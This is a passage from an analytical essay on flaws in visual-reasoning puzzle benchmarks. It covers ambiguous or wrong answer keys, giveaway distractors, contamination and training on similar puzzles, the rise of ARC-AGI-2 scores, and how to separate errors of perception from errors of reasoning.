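The explanation Cai and colleagues print with the puzzle amounts to adding the two left-hand numbers and subtracting the top-right one, which gives 7. Doubling the top-left number, adding the bottom-left one and subtracting 10 also works for all three complete figures, but gives 14. That isn't among the options, which are 4, 5, 6 and 7, so a solver who finds this second rule will know to look for another.

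### Rival rules in generated puzzles

A program that builds a puzzle from a rule can guarantee that its answer fits the rule. It can't guarantee that no other rule leads to a different option. Suppose a RAVEN-style matrix has these shades, and the program is using addition along the rows:

| First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | ? |

The program's answer is 4. A person might instead notice that the first two rows both end in 3, and choose 3. A second answer like this is possible whenever the first two rows end in the same shade and the third row has a different sum. That will happen in one in five matrices with the addition rule if a program picks every permitted pair of starting shades equally often.

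The rival matters only if one of the wrong options has that shade and is otherwise correct. A solver who knows that the rules run along the rows can also dismiss it, but the instructions in a zero-shot test may not mention this. A more careful program could test every option against all the rules in its library, along both rows and columns, and discard the matrix if a wrong option fits as well as the marked answer. It would still miss any rule that its author hadn't thought of.

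### What an exam key guarantees

Cai and colleagues write that taking *MM-IQ*'s puzzles from professional exams "ensures its correctness and validity". Exam writers have good reason to avoid disputed questions, since candidates' careers depend on the results. But an answer key records the writers' judgement and doesn't prove that the other options are wrong.

Some of the puzzles that Cai and colleagues chose as illustrations may have more than one right answer. In the one that starts with a hat, roller skates and gloves, the last row has screwdrivers, a stool and a gap. The marked answer is a padlock, and the printed explanation is that the row contains household or utility items. A fire extinguisher, another of the options, is surely a household item too. The exam's writers may have had a more precise rule in mind, but the explanation doesn't give one.

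The marked answer is even harder to justify in a puzzle about symmetry. The solver sees a cylinder, a circle with two vertical lines, a rectangle inside a square, and a circle containing two small circles. The marked answer is a trapezoid with an X inside. A model first described the trapezoid as having vertical symmetry, then chose it for its rotational symmetry, which a trapezoid doesn't have. The options also include a recycling symbol, which usually looks the same after a third of a turn and would be a better choice if rotation were the rule.

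The intended rule is probably mirror symmetry, which all four figures have. But another option is a cube, which also has mirror symmetry if the solver judges the solid rather than the drawing of it. The model's explanation treats the cylinder as a solid.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got credit despite a weak argument. It counted 2, 3, 4 and 5 points in the figures of one sequence and predicted 6 for the next. By its own count, three of the four options had 6 points. It picked the hexagon, which was the marked answer, because the hexagon's points were "interconnected". The real rule is probably that a line joins every pair of points, in which case the puzzle has one good answer and the model's explanation gave only part of the reason for it.

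In puzzles made from photographs, the examples can be wrong. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) documents such errors in Bongard-OpenWorld, a set of Bongard problems with pictures of real scenes. The rule in one problem is "wooden floor living room", but two of the pictures that should follow it show a dining area and a staircase. A careful solver would conclude that only the floor matters and lose marks for accepting a kitchen with a wooden floor.

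### Options that give the answer away

Even a puzzle with one right answer is a poor test if a model can find that answer from the options alone. The majority-feature shortcut does this by picking the option whose features are most common among the options. Suppose the right answer is three black arrows pointing up, and the distractors are three white arrows pointing up, two black arrows pointing up and three black arrows pointing left. Only the right answer has the most common number, colour and direction.

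The trick works for any number of options, as long as the distractors don't all change the same feature. Distractors that change the same feature must give it different values, or they would be identical, so each wrong value appears only once. The right value appears at least twice, in the correct option and in every distractor that changes a different feature.

A designer can prevent this by combining the changes. The four options could be three black arrows, three white arrows, two black arrows, and two white arrows, all pointing up. Each number and each colour then appears twice, so counting features doesn't help. But direction no longer varies, so the puzzle can't test whether the solver found the rule for direction. With eight options, the designer could balance all three features.

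The simplest way to detect giveaway options is to hide the rest of the puzzle and have a model answer from the options alone. On 1,000 puzzles with four options each, a score above about 27.7% would be hard to explain by luck.

Few of the teams describe such a test. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had people check the natural-image puzzles in *VRIQ* for options that a solver could identify without using the rule, but they don't mention checking the abstract ones. The reviewers of VisReason removed questions that a solver could answer from the text alone or the picture alone, but this doesn't help when the options are part of the picture.

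The low scores on *MM-IQ* and *VisuLogic* in 2025 are mildly reassuring. If the options had revealed the answers in a way those models could detect, the models would have scored well above 25%. Newer models perceive figures better and might find cues that the older ones missed.

### How the teams checked their answers

The benchmarks differ in whether people solved the puzzles or only looked them over:

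| Benchmark | Who checked | What they did | What the team kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MM-IQ* | two annotators | filtered the collection | puzzles that need abstract reasoning about the picture |
| *VisuLogic* | human reviewers | reviewed every remaining puzzle | puzzles they considered valid |
| VisReason | two reviewers per question | reviewed picture, question and answer together | questions with a unique, well-defined answer |
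| *VRIQ* | two solvers per puzzle | solved it independently | puzzles on which both agreed |
| Visual Reasoning Benchmark | three markers per question | solved it independently | questions on which at least two agreed |

Solving a puzzle without seeing the marked answer is a much stronger check than reviewing that answer. A reviewer who sees that the marked answer to the dot puzzle is 7 will probably look for a reason, find that the steps are 1, 2 and 3, and approve it. If the marked answer were 8, the same reviewer would notice the doubling and approve that. Solvers have to choose for themselves, and two of them may choose different answers.

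For the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, Huti and colleagues let markers decline to answer if they thought no option was right. The team based the answer key on the markers' answers, even though some of the exams had published official keys. It kept the 43 questions on which one marker disagreed with the other two, reasoning that these were probably harder because one person had got them wrong. But that marker may instead have found a different rule that also fit the puzzle.

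The team dropped 34 questions on which the three markers reached no majority. All three agreed on 658 of the 701 questions that remained, as one would expect if each marker were right about 98% of the time. Markers that accurate would fail to reach a majority on fewer than one in 700 ordinary questions, so the dropped questions were probably either faulty or far harder than the rest.

Worked solutions need checking as well as answers. In one *PRISM-Bench* task, the model reads a step-by-step solution containing one deliberate error and has to find the first wrong step. The paper's lead author, Yusu Qian, withdrew it on 1 December 2025, writing that the reference data for this task "contains hallucination introduced by gpt".

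Such accidental errors can spoil an item even when the deliberate error is correctly marked, because they may come before it. If the deliberate error is in the fifth step and each earlier step has a 3% chance of being wrong by accident, the marked step won't be the first wrong one in about 11% of solutions. The notice doesn't mention the answers to the puzzles themselves, which may be fine.

### How much agreement proves

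Two solvers can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that each is right with probability p, that they work independently, and that their errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. They agree on the right answer with probability p² and on the same wrong answer with probability (1 − p)² / 3. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is therefore

((1 − p)² / 3) / (p² + (1 − p)² / 3).

The table gives this share for three levels of accuracy. The last column shows the worst case, in which every error falls on the same tempting option instead of being spread evenly.

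| Each solver's accuracy | Puzzles on which they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Wrong, if all errors fall on one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 52% | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| 51.4% | 34% | 23% | 47% |

Agreement is thus strong evidence for an answer only when the solvers are good. The 51.4% in the last row is the human score on *VisuLogic*. If a team made a key for such puzzles by keeping only those on which two people of that ability agreed, it would discard two-thirds of the puzzles and have wrong answers for almost a quarter of the rest.

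When more than one rule fits a puzzle, two solvers are still likely to choose the same answer, partly because good distractors are designed to be tempting. Solvers who have practised for the same exam may also look for the same features. If so, their agreement shows that the answer is popular with people like them, but not that it is the only right one.

The check works much better when a key already exists, because the key acts as a third opinion. Suppose an exam's key is wrong for 5% of its puzzles, and a team keeps a puzzle only if two solvers both reach the marked answer. If each solver is right 51.4% of the time, the share of wrong answers falls from 5% to about 0.5%, although the team keeps only a quarter of the puzzles. If each is right 90% of the time, the share falls below 0.01%. These figures again assume that errors are independent. Even so, checking an existing key this way is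 much better than leaving it untested or making a key only from the solvers' answers, and it would work equally well for generated puzzles.

The main drawback of requiring solvers to agree is that it removes hard puzzles along with faulty ones. Suppose a collection has no faulty puzzles, and half are easy ones that 95% of people solve, while the other half are hard ones that 50% solve. If a team keeps only the puzzles on which two solvers agree and uses the agreed answer as the key, hard puzzles will make up only 27% of the result. The average human score will rise from 72.5% to about 81% without any change in people's ability.

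### What wrong keys do to a score

Let a be the share of puzzles that a model really gets right and e the share of keys that are wrong. The model loses credit for right answers wherever the key is wrong, but it gains a little when one of its own errors happens to match a wrong key. With errors spread evenly over the other three options, its score will be

a × (1 − e) + e × (1 − a) / 3.

If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that really solves 80% will score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 / 3, or about 73%. The loss grows with ability:

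| True accuracy, % | Score with 10% wrong keys, % |
|---|---|
| 25 | 25.0 |
| 50 | 46.7 |
| 80 | 72.7 |
| 90 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 90.0 |

Wrong answer keys don't lower the expected score of a model that guesses, so they can't explain why models scored around 25% on *MM-IQ* and *VisuLogic* in 2025. They matter more now that the best models solve a majority of some sets. They also shrink the measured differences between models, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 8.7.

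A perfect solver can't score more than 90% on this set. A model that scored clearly higher would have to match some of the wrong marked answers, most likely because they were in its training data.

### Hard puzzles and faulty ones

When every model fails a puzzle, the puzzle may be hard or its answer key may be wrong. No one seems to have measured how often each happens with abstract puzzles, but Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured it for photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection in which each image is labelled with the object it shows. Two separate teams have had people relabel its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could check the original labels of the images that models got wrong.

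According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, rising to 28% among the images that one standard model got wrong. All 66 models in Guo's main group failed on the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those had wrong labels. These figures imply that the 1,892 images include about one in five of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

Another 26% of the images that every model got wrong had correct labels but showed several labelled objects. A model could name something in the picture and get no credit, just as a puzzle solver can get no credit for finding a different rule that fits. Only 11% were the kind of hard image a researcher would look for. These had one labelled object and a correct label, and no model named anything that was present.

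The proportions may be quite different for puzzles. ImageNet models usually choose among 1,000 labels, but one published selection method limits the choice to 200. When Guo repeated that method, 24.1% of the selected images had wrong labels, far below the 60.4% predicted from the other results. A puzzle with four options limits the choice much more. In 2025, most models were also guessing on abstract puzzles, so their failures showed almost nothing about which marked answers were wrong.

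Still, the method would be useful with today's stronger models. A benchmark's makers could list the puzzles on which several good models choose the same unmarked option, then have new people solve them without seeing the answer key. The models may share a mistake, so their agreement isn't enough to change an answer, but it is an easy way to decide which answers to check.

Correcting an answer key doesn't necessarily change the ranking of models much. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that an earlier model failed, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring models against new labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. Corrections can lower a score as well as raise it, since a model may lose credit for answers that matched a wrong label.

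### Why people score 51% on some sets and 90% on another

The gap between the human scores on *VRIQ* and those on *MM-IQ* and *VisuLogic* isn't just a matter of which kinds of puzzle each set contains, because it remains within similar categories. These are the scores, in percent:

| Kind of puzzle | *MM-IQ* | *VisuLogic* | *VRIQ*, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and arithmetic | 45.0 | 45.3 | – |
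| Shifts, rotations and flips | 55.6 | 71.1 | 93.3 |
| Solids | 47.5 | 52.7 | 85.0 |
| Symmetry and similar properties | 60.1 | 50.0 | – |
| All puzzles | 51.3 | 51.4 | 90.3 |

The *MM-IQ* column is the hardest to interpret, because Cai and colleagues don't report who the people were, how many took part or how long they had. Each puzzle seems to have received a single answer, since scores such as 65.79% on concrete objects (25 of 38 puzzles) and 46.67% on visual instruction (21 of 45) match whole numbers of puzzles.

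A high human score limits how many of the marked answers can be wrong. If people choose the marked answer 90.3% of the time, no more than about 10% of the marked answers can be wrong, apart from sampling error and cases where people make the same mistake as the answer key. With a human score of 51.4%, almost 49% could be wrong.

But wrong keys are unlikely to explain most of the gap. About 45% of the keys in *VisuLogic* would have to be wrong for people who would otherwise score 90.3% to score 51.4%. Kimi-K3 has since scored 65.7% on what were probably 400 of the same puzzles, which would be nearly impossible with that many wrong keys unless the model had seen the keys. If 10% of the keys were wrong, correcting them would raise the human score by only about four points.

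Most of the gap must therefore come from harder puzzles, less time or different people. The *VisuLogic* limit of two to five minutes per puzzle may be too short for someone who has to count lines, then angles, then crossings before finding the feature that matters. That could be why people did much worse on its quantity puzzles than on its position puzzles.

Two experiments would separate these explanations. The first would give some of the *VisuLogic* participants unlimited time and measure how far their scores rise. The second would swap the puzzles, so that people like the *VRIQ* volunteers solve *VisuLogic* without a time limit and science students solve *VRIQ* with one. If *VisuLogic* scores stayed near 51% in both experiments, the cause would have to be in the puzzles.

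Telling hard puzzles from faulty ones requires many people's answers to the same puzzle, and the existing studies have too few. Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 human answers to 1,000 puzzles, but each participant got ten puzzles at random, so about 37% of the puzzles probably had no human answer. *VRIQ* has two answers for each puzzle in its human test, which can show when both people chose the same option other than the marked answer, but not much more.

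Collecting 40 answers per puzzle would make it easier to distinguish a hard puzzle from one with a wrong marked answer or two reasonable rules. If the puzzle is hard but the marked answer is correct, the wrong answers may be scattered, and people who do well on the rest of the test should choose the marked answer more often than others do. If the marked answer is wrong, those strong solvers will tend to agree on a different option. If there are two reasonable rules, they will split between two options. The testers could then show the official explanation to people who chose another answer and ask whether it convinced them.

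Testing 100 puzzles this way would require 4,000 answers, or 400 people solving ten puzzles each. Exam-practice platforms may already have the data. Zhang, Ji and colleagues took their human accuracy figures for ReasonBench from one such platform, FenBi. A record of which wrong options FenBi's users chose would be more informative than the percentage who answered correctly.

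## Whether models have seen the puzzles or trained on their kind

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the actual puzzles and their answers (contamination), or because it was trained on thousands of similar puzzles. Exam puzzles are open to both problems. Puzzles generated after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, but the model may still have trained on similar ones, because anyone with a generator can use it to make training puzzles.

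### Memorised exam answers

Exam puzzles often appear online with both an answer and a full explanation. *VisuRiddles* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,275 puzzles, each with an expert's analysis, and took the exam-style ones from the Chinese civil service exam. Xu and colleagues had reference solutions for *VisuLogic* and used them to write hints for one experiment. A model trained on web pages that explain such puzzles could learn the rule and the answer together.

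The scores from 2025 suggest that this had not happened much by then. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the puzzles and guesses on the rest. With four options, its score will be

c + (1 − c) / 4.

The best commercial model that Xu and colleagues tested scored 28.1%, so it could have memorised the answers to about 4% of the puzzles, or 8% at the top of the margin of error. Publishing the puzzles online evidently wasn't enough for models to memorise them.

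The same calculation is much less reassuring for newer models. A model could match Kimi-K3's 65.7% by memorising 54% of the answers and guessing the rest. Kimi-K3 probably didn't reach its score this way, because it scored much lower without resized pictures and zoom, and a model that had memorised the answers should have needed less help to see the details. But the score alone doesn't rule out that it memorised a smaller share of the answers, such as 10%.

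Translating the questions into English, as *MM-IQ* and *VisuRiddles* do, offers little protection if a model has already seen the puzzles, because it can recognise them from the pictures alone.

A tester could check whether a model has memorised answer letters by reordering the options so that every right answer gets a new letter. A model that had memorised "C" for a puzzle would then get it wrong, and the drop in its score would roughly equal the share of answers it had memorised. In many exam puzzles the options are part of the picture, so the tester would have to cut up and reassemble the image. The test would also miss a model that had memorised the right figure or the explanation.

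### Practice on similar puzzles

Xu and colleagues published 4,296 training puzzles from the same sources as *VisuLogic* and checked that none overlapped with the test. InternVL2.5-38B's score on the test rose from 25.5% to 31.1% with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each training puzzle repeatedly and training makes the successful responses more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised the score only to 27.9%.

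The gain from reinforcement learning is probably real, since the margin of error on the difference is about four points. The model improved from 24.4% to 31.2% on counting puzzles but got slightly worse on puzzles about position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, rose only from 26.0% to 28.0%, which could be chance.

Yan and colleagues trained the same small model on generated puzzles instead. They took common rules from civil service exams and other standardised tests and wrote a program, the VisuRiddles Synthesizer, that makes new puzzles with those rules. It has 20 exam-style rules:

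| Kind of puzzle | Rules in the generator |
|---|---|
| Counting | lines, curves, angles, right angles, enclosed areas, separate parts |
| Style | AND, OR, XOR and XNOR between figures |
| Attributes | symmetry and similar properties of single elements or groups |
| Position | shifting, rotating, flipping |
| Solids | unfolding, three views, reconstruction, matching views, multiple views |

XNOR, which isn't in PGM, is the opposite of XOR. It fills each part of the third figure where the first two match. The generator also makes RAVEN-style matrices and Sudoku grids.

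To make a puzzle, the program picks a rule and a layout, chooses figures from a library of about 5,000 icons, and draws the puzzle and its answer options. In one counting puzzle, the figures have one, three, five and seven right angles, and the answer has nine. The program also writes a description of every figure, for example which of its eight triangles are filled.

Yan and colleagues wanted worked solutions to train their model on, but commercial models made too many mistakes when working from the pictures. So they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash these descriptions instead, had it write out its reasoning, and discarded any solution that ended in the wrong answer. They first trained their model to imitate the solutions to 20,000 generated puzzles, then trained it on 4,000 more puzzles with reinforcement learning.

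After training, the small model's score on *VisuRiddles* rose from 24.6% to 46.8%, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5. Part of this gain came from 200 generated test puzzles, 100 Sudoku grids and 100 RAVEN-style matrices. On the Sudoku grids, the model went from 0% to 46%, while GPT-5 scored 2%. A small model is unlikely to be that much better at reasoning than GPT-5, but this one had practised on Sudoku pictures in the required answer format.

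### How far the gains carry over

The other 800 puzzles in *VisuRiddles* come from the civil service exam, so they are a fairer test. Yan and colleagues also tested their model on *VisuLogic*, whose categories are almost the same. This makes it possible to compare how models do on the two sets (in percent):

| Model | *VisuRiddles*, exam puzzles only | *VisuLogic* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.5 | 26.3 |
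| o3 | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5 | 32.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained by Yan and colleagues | 44.6 | 30.6 |

The first five models' scores on the two sets differ by at most 3.5 points, while the trained model's differ by 14. Training raised its score by about 20 points on the exam puzzles in *VisuRiddles* but by only 4.6 on *VisuLogic*, so less than a quarter of the gain carried over.

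Counting puzzles account for much of the difference. The model's accuracy on them rose from 24.4% to 39.6% on *VisuRiddles*, but only from 27.6% to 28.9% on *VisuLogic*, where they make up over a third of the test. Gains on puzzles about solids carried over better, at 27 points on *VisuRiddles* and 9 on *VisuLogic*.

It isn't clear why the gains were so different. The training puzzles were newly drawn, so the model can't simply have memorised the test. One possible reason is that Yan and colleagues used *VisuRiddles* itself to compare several training methods. Choosing the method that does best on a test tends to favour that test, even if none of its puzzles are in the training data. The generator may also cover the counting rules in *VisuRiddles* better than those in *VisuLogic*. Listing the rule behind each puzzle in both sets would show whether it does.

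The generated puzzles still worked at least as well as real ones. The same model scored 30.6% on *VisuLogic* after training on the generated puzzles, compared with 28.0% after reinforcement learning on 4,296 puzzles from *VisuLogic*'s own sources. The difference could be chance, and the generated set was several times larger and included explanations. But developers can apparently prepare a model for an exam benchmark without using the exam puzzles.

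A benchmark's makers can't prevent models from training on similar puzzles by keeping their own off the web. They can test for such training with a second set of similar puzzles from a different team. If a model leads by 15 points on one set and by two on the other, much of the 15-point lead probably comes from such training.

### Altered and freshly made puzzles

*VRIQ* alters exam puzzles but keeps their rules. This is a weak defence against a model trained on explanations of the original puzzles, because a rule such as "count the right angles" still works after stars replace the hexagons.

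Testers could also use altered puzzles to measure contamination, by comparing a model's scores on the original and altered versions. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of the originals and can solve half of all puzzles without relying on memory. It will get all of the memorised originals right but only half of their altered versions, so its score will fall by 10 percentage points.

The comparison works only if the two versions are equally hard. *VRIQ* redrew its puzzles in a common layout, which may have made them easier to read and could hide a drop in score. The tester could check for this by redrawing some newly written puzzles in the same way. No model can have memorised those, so any change in score would come from the redrawing.

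A more thorough defence is to make new puzzles for each test, as PuzzleBench does. With a generator, this takes only a new random seed, but the rules usually stay the same. If a tester drew a fresh set from the VisuRiddles Synthesizer, a model trained on that generator would have practised all 20 of its exam-style rules.

New sets also make scores harder to compare. If two models each score around 50% on different sets of 500 puzzles, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about six points. Giving both models the same set reduces this error, but the set has to be newer than both models. Each time a new model comes out, testers have to retest the old ones on the new set or accept the larger error.

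### Hidden puzzles

Testers can reuse a puzzle set for years as long as it stays hidden. How well it is protected depends on where the model runs. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on solving ARC tasks, says that entries tested on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 run offline for up to 12 hours on limited hardware. The tasks therefore never leave the organisers' machines.

Tests of commercial models on the semi-private tasks depend on the company's agreement not to keep the tasks. In June 2026, ARC Prize delayed its tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention.

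A company that kept the tasks would not have the answers, but a person or a strong model could work them out from the examples in each task, which demonstrate the rule. ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 semi-private tasks, so 12 leaked ones could raise a score by up to 10 points. A delay takes less work than replacing the set, since every new task has to go through human testing.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) measures how much a system learns over a long series of tasks, and uses a private set to check whether developers have tuned their systems to the public series. If a system learns less on the private set by more than the margins of error, the paper treats the gap as a sign of tuning.

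Making the two sets equally difficult is hard. *Continual-ARC* partly uses the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The researchers couldn't get hidden games, so they had AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 write 28 candidates. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 19% of the levels in the first 22, compared with 28% in the public games. The researchers then simplified the eight games in which Kimi had solved no levels, using smaller boards, fewer pieces or shorter first levels.

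Adjusting the games was sensible, but using a model to set the difficulty could hide the effect the comparison is meant to detect. The public games had been online for months, so Kimi may have done better on them partly because it had trained on them or on similar games. If so, making the private games easier until its scores on the two sets matched would mask that advantage. It would be better to match the difficulty using people who had never played either set.

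### How the ARC-AGI-2 record rose from 24% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2's private tasks are a useful test of how much training on similar puzzles can achieve, because entrants can't have seen the tasks themselves. ARC Prize runs the competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winner scored 24.03% for about $0.20 per task.

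The winning team, NVARC, was made up of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. Their small language model, with about four billion parameters (adjustable values), did better than far larger and more expensive models. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), they trained it on 3.26 million samples, made by generating puzzles and varying them.

Some of NVARC's training puzzles came from RE-ARC, a set of generators for the training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. RE-ARC can produce any number of new grids for each task, but they all follow that task's original rule. NVARC also trained on ConceptARC, so its score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that it can solve unfamiliar puzzles.

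The system followed the design of an earlier one by a team called the ARChitects, which had scored 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. That design has four steps:

1. Train a language model on many tasks, with the grids written as text.
2. For each test task, train the model again on that task's own examples.
3. Have it generate several possible answers, dropping any that it considers too unlikely.
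4. Rotate or reflect the task, check how likely each answer seems in each version, and choose the one that does best overall.

The second step is called test-time training. If a task has three examples, the system can hide each in turn and train the model to predict it from the other two, which gives three practice tasks. Rotating and reflecting these gives eight versions of each, or 24 in total, and swapping the colours gives many more. None of this requires the answer to the test grid.

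The first step trains the system on the same kind of puzzle. The second is closer to what the benchmark is meant to measure, because the system uses a few examples to learn a rule it may not have seen before. The final score doesn't show how much each step contributed.

ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, 67 points above the 2025 score, and four teams passed the 85% target. With 120 private tasks, the margins of error are about eight points for the 2025 score and five for the 2026 score, so luck can't explain the gain.

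Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, since the tasks were hidden and the systems ran offline. Entrants may have learned a little from repeated scoring, as they did in the ARC-AGI-1 competitions, but hardly enough to take four separate teams from below 25% to above 85%.

The winning systems were almost certainly built for the format. Competition entries have to run without internet access, which rules out commercial models that run on their makers' computers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the Kaggle systems as purpose-built for the contest, with a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Press coverage of the 2026 results credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation in general terms, which suggests that the winning systems still adjusted to each task.

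The scores of small models are further evidence of how much specialised training can do. In 2025, a seven-million-parameter network called TRM, trained from scratch on ARC data, scored 7.8% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. The two scores may not be directly comparable. Models this small can't have much general knowledge, so most of their ability presumably comes from training on grid puzzles.

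The 91.25% is still meaningful even though the system was built for the format, because a system that has practised on millions of grids still has to work out the rule of each private task. How impressive that is depends on whether the rule was already in its training data. ARC Prize removed overlapping tasks from its own sets, but it couldn't remove overlaps with puzzles that competitors would generate later.

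ARC Prize is well placed to check this because it has the private tasks and the winning solutions are open source. It could search the winners' training puzzles for each private task's rule, then compare their accuracy on tasks with and without a close match. If the winners did about as well on both, that would show they can find new rules, at least in coloured grids. If they solved nearly all the matched tasks and few of the others, the jump from 24% to 91% would mostly reflect better coverage of the rules in training.

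The check would have to use tasks that people find about equally hard, since tasks with unusual rules may also be harder. It would be most useful soon, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page lists 2026 as the benchmark's last year in an official Kaggle contest.

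## Whether a wrong answer shows a failure to see or a failure to reason

Suppose a puzzle shows figures with three, five and seven lines, and a model picks an option with eight lines instead of the one with nine. The model may have miscounted the lines, or it may have counted them correctly and continued the sequence wrongly. Either mistake lowers its accuracy by the same amount. *Do You See Me* (2025) lists an arithmetic mistake as another possibility, and argues that testers have to read a model's reasoning as well as its answer to tell these errors apart.

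If a model can't make out the figures in a puzzle, its low score is poor evidence about its ability to find rules. The cause of a wrong answer also affects what developers should fix, since better reasoning won't help much if the model can't count the lines.

One way to separate the two is to give the model a correct description of the picture and measure how much its score rises. *Lost in Perception* (2026), which deals with physics and geometry problems, compares several versions of each problem:

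- the question alone
- the question with the picture, as in an ordinary test
- the question with a model's description of the picture
- the question with a correct description

The rise from the picture to the correct description measures how much the model loses by having to see for itself.

A generator can output a correct description of every puzzle it makes, because it sets every shape and position. Exam puzzles come without descriptions, and Yan and colleagues point out that writing them by hand takes a lot of expert work and that commercial models write them badly.

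Even a correct description of a puzzle can reveal part of the solution. RAVEN's program could list each figure's shape, size and shade, but those are exactly the features the puzzles' rules use. In the *MM-IQ* puzzle whose figures all have seven crossings, the hard part is thinking to count the crossings. If the description gives their number, the solver no longer has to think of counting them, and if it leaves the number out, the puzzle may be impossible. Noticing the right feature takes both seeing and reasoning, so a description can't separate the two perfectly.

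### Questions about the picture

For MARVEL, Jiang and colleagues added four questions to each of their 770 puzzles. Three ask how many panels there are in the top part, among the options and in the whole puzzle. The fourth asks about a detail and has two possible answers, for example whether the dot in choice 4 is inside or outside the star. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the nine models on the puzzles themselves, had these results in 2024:

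| Task | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| The puzzle (guessing gives 25%) | 28.8 |
| The detail question (guessing gives 50%) | 47.3 |
| All three panel counts | 44.9 |
| All four questions about the picture | 20.1 |
| All four questions and the puzzle | 6.0 |

The model got at least one of the three counts wrong in more than half of the puzzles, even though no puzzle has more than 12 panels. Jiang and colleagues conclude that poor perception limits the models' reasoning.

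The results support this only in part. Claude answered all four questions correctly for 155 puzzles and solved 46 of those (30%), hardly better than its 28.8% on the whole set. If poor sight had been its only problem, it should have done much better on the puzzles it saw correctly. But four correct answers don't prove it saw the puzzle correctly. Its answers to the detail questions were no better than guesses, so many of the correct ones were probably luck. And one detail of one option is a small part of what a solver needs to see.

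### Descriptions in place of sight

Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on 95 of the puzzles with text descriptions added to the pictures. GPT-4V described each panel, and people corrected its descriptions. GPT-4V's score rose from 21.1% to 65.3%, close to the human average of 68.9% on MARVEL. Claude 3 Opus's rose from 30.5% to 55.8%. The five small open-weight models gained at most seven points, and one lost nine, so they apparently couldn't use the descriptions.

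A gain of 44 points on 95 puzzles is far too large to be chance, but the descriptions may have contained hints. The people who corrected them tried not to introduce "unrelated details", and they needed some idea of the rule to decide which details were related.

Xu and colleagues got a very different result on *VisuLogic*. They gave eight text-only models a description of each picture, and the models scored between 22.8% and 28.0%, compared with 24.9% for random guessing. They conclude that reasoning from text alone isn't enough and that these puzzles require visual reasoning.

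The other possibility is that the descriptions were poor. GPT-4o wrote them, and it scored only 26.3% on the puzzles when given the pictures. Xu and colleagues report that the descriptions often left out critical details. One omitted the number and arrangement of black and white dots, so a text-only model couldn't have solved that puzzle however well it reasoned.

Poor descriptions seem the likelier explanation, at least for puzzles with flat figures. Many of MARVEL's puzzles also come from websites for civil service candidates, and GPT-4V solved most of the sample it was tested on when given corrected descriptions. Solids may be harder to describe. A researcher could settle the question by asking one group of people to describe 200 *VisuLogic* puzzles and another group to solve them from the text alone. If the second group also failed, the descriptions would be missing information needed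 to solve the puzzles.

Xu and colleagues also gave hints about the solution, which help with finding the rule rather than seeing the picture. The hints raised the human score from 51.4% to 83.6%, but the best model, Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, rose only from 28.1% to 37.0%. People evidently saw the figures well enough and mostly needed help finding the rule. The models needed something more, which could be better perception or a better ability to apply a rule. Judging by the exact percentages, the models got hints on only 200 puzzles, so the 37.0% has a margin of error of almost seven points.

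### Perception in VisuRiddles

Yan and colleagues make the strongest claim for perception, calling it "a primary bottleneck" in the title of their paper. They gave two models generated puzzles, first as pictures and then as the generator's own descriptions, with no picture. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Kind of puzzle | GPT-4o, picture | GPT-4o, description | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, picture | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, description |
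|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 35 | 62 | 41 | 73 |
| Style | 32 | 53 | 43 | 83 |
| Attributes | 38 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Position | 36 | 68 | 32 | 79 |
| Solids | 32 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 15 | 0 | 65 |
| RAVEN-style matrices | 20 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Average | 27.6 | 57.6 | 30.9 | 73.6 |

(Yan and colleagues print an average of 60.1% for GPT-4o with descriptions, but their seven category scores average 57.6%.)

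Both models more than doubled their scores when given text descriptions, so perception was clearly a large part of their difficulty, though how large is less certain. Both solved every puzzle about solids from the text, probably because the descriptions already spelled out most of the spatial relationships. On the RAVEN-style matrices, GPT-4o still failed three times out of four with a full description, and those failures are hard to attribute to perception. Qwen's 10% on pictures of these matrices is also odd, because the same model scored 62% on the RAVEN-style matrices in the *VisuRiddles* benchmark itself.

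The generated puzzles also have easier rules than exam puzzles. Yan and colleagues kept the rules easy because they wanted to use the puzzles to train perception. When the rule is easy, most errors will be errors of perception, so the experiment probably overstates how much perception matters in the exam puzzles.

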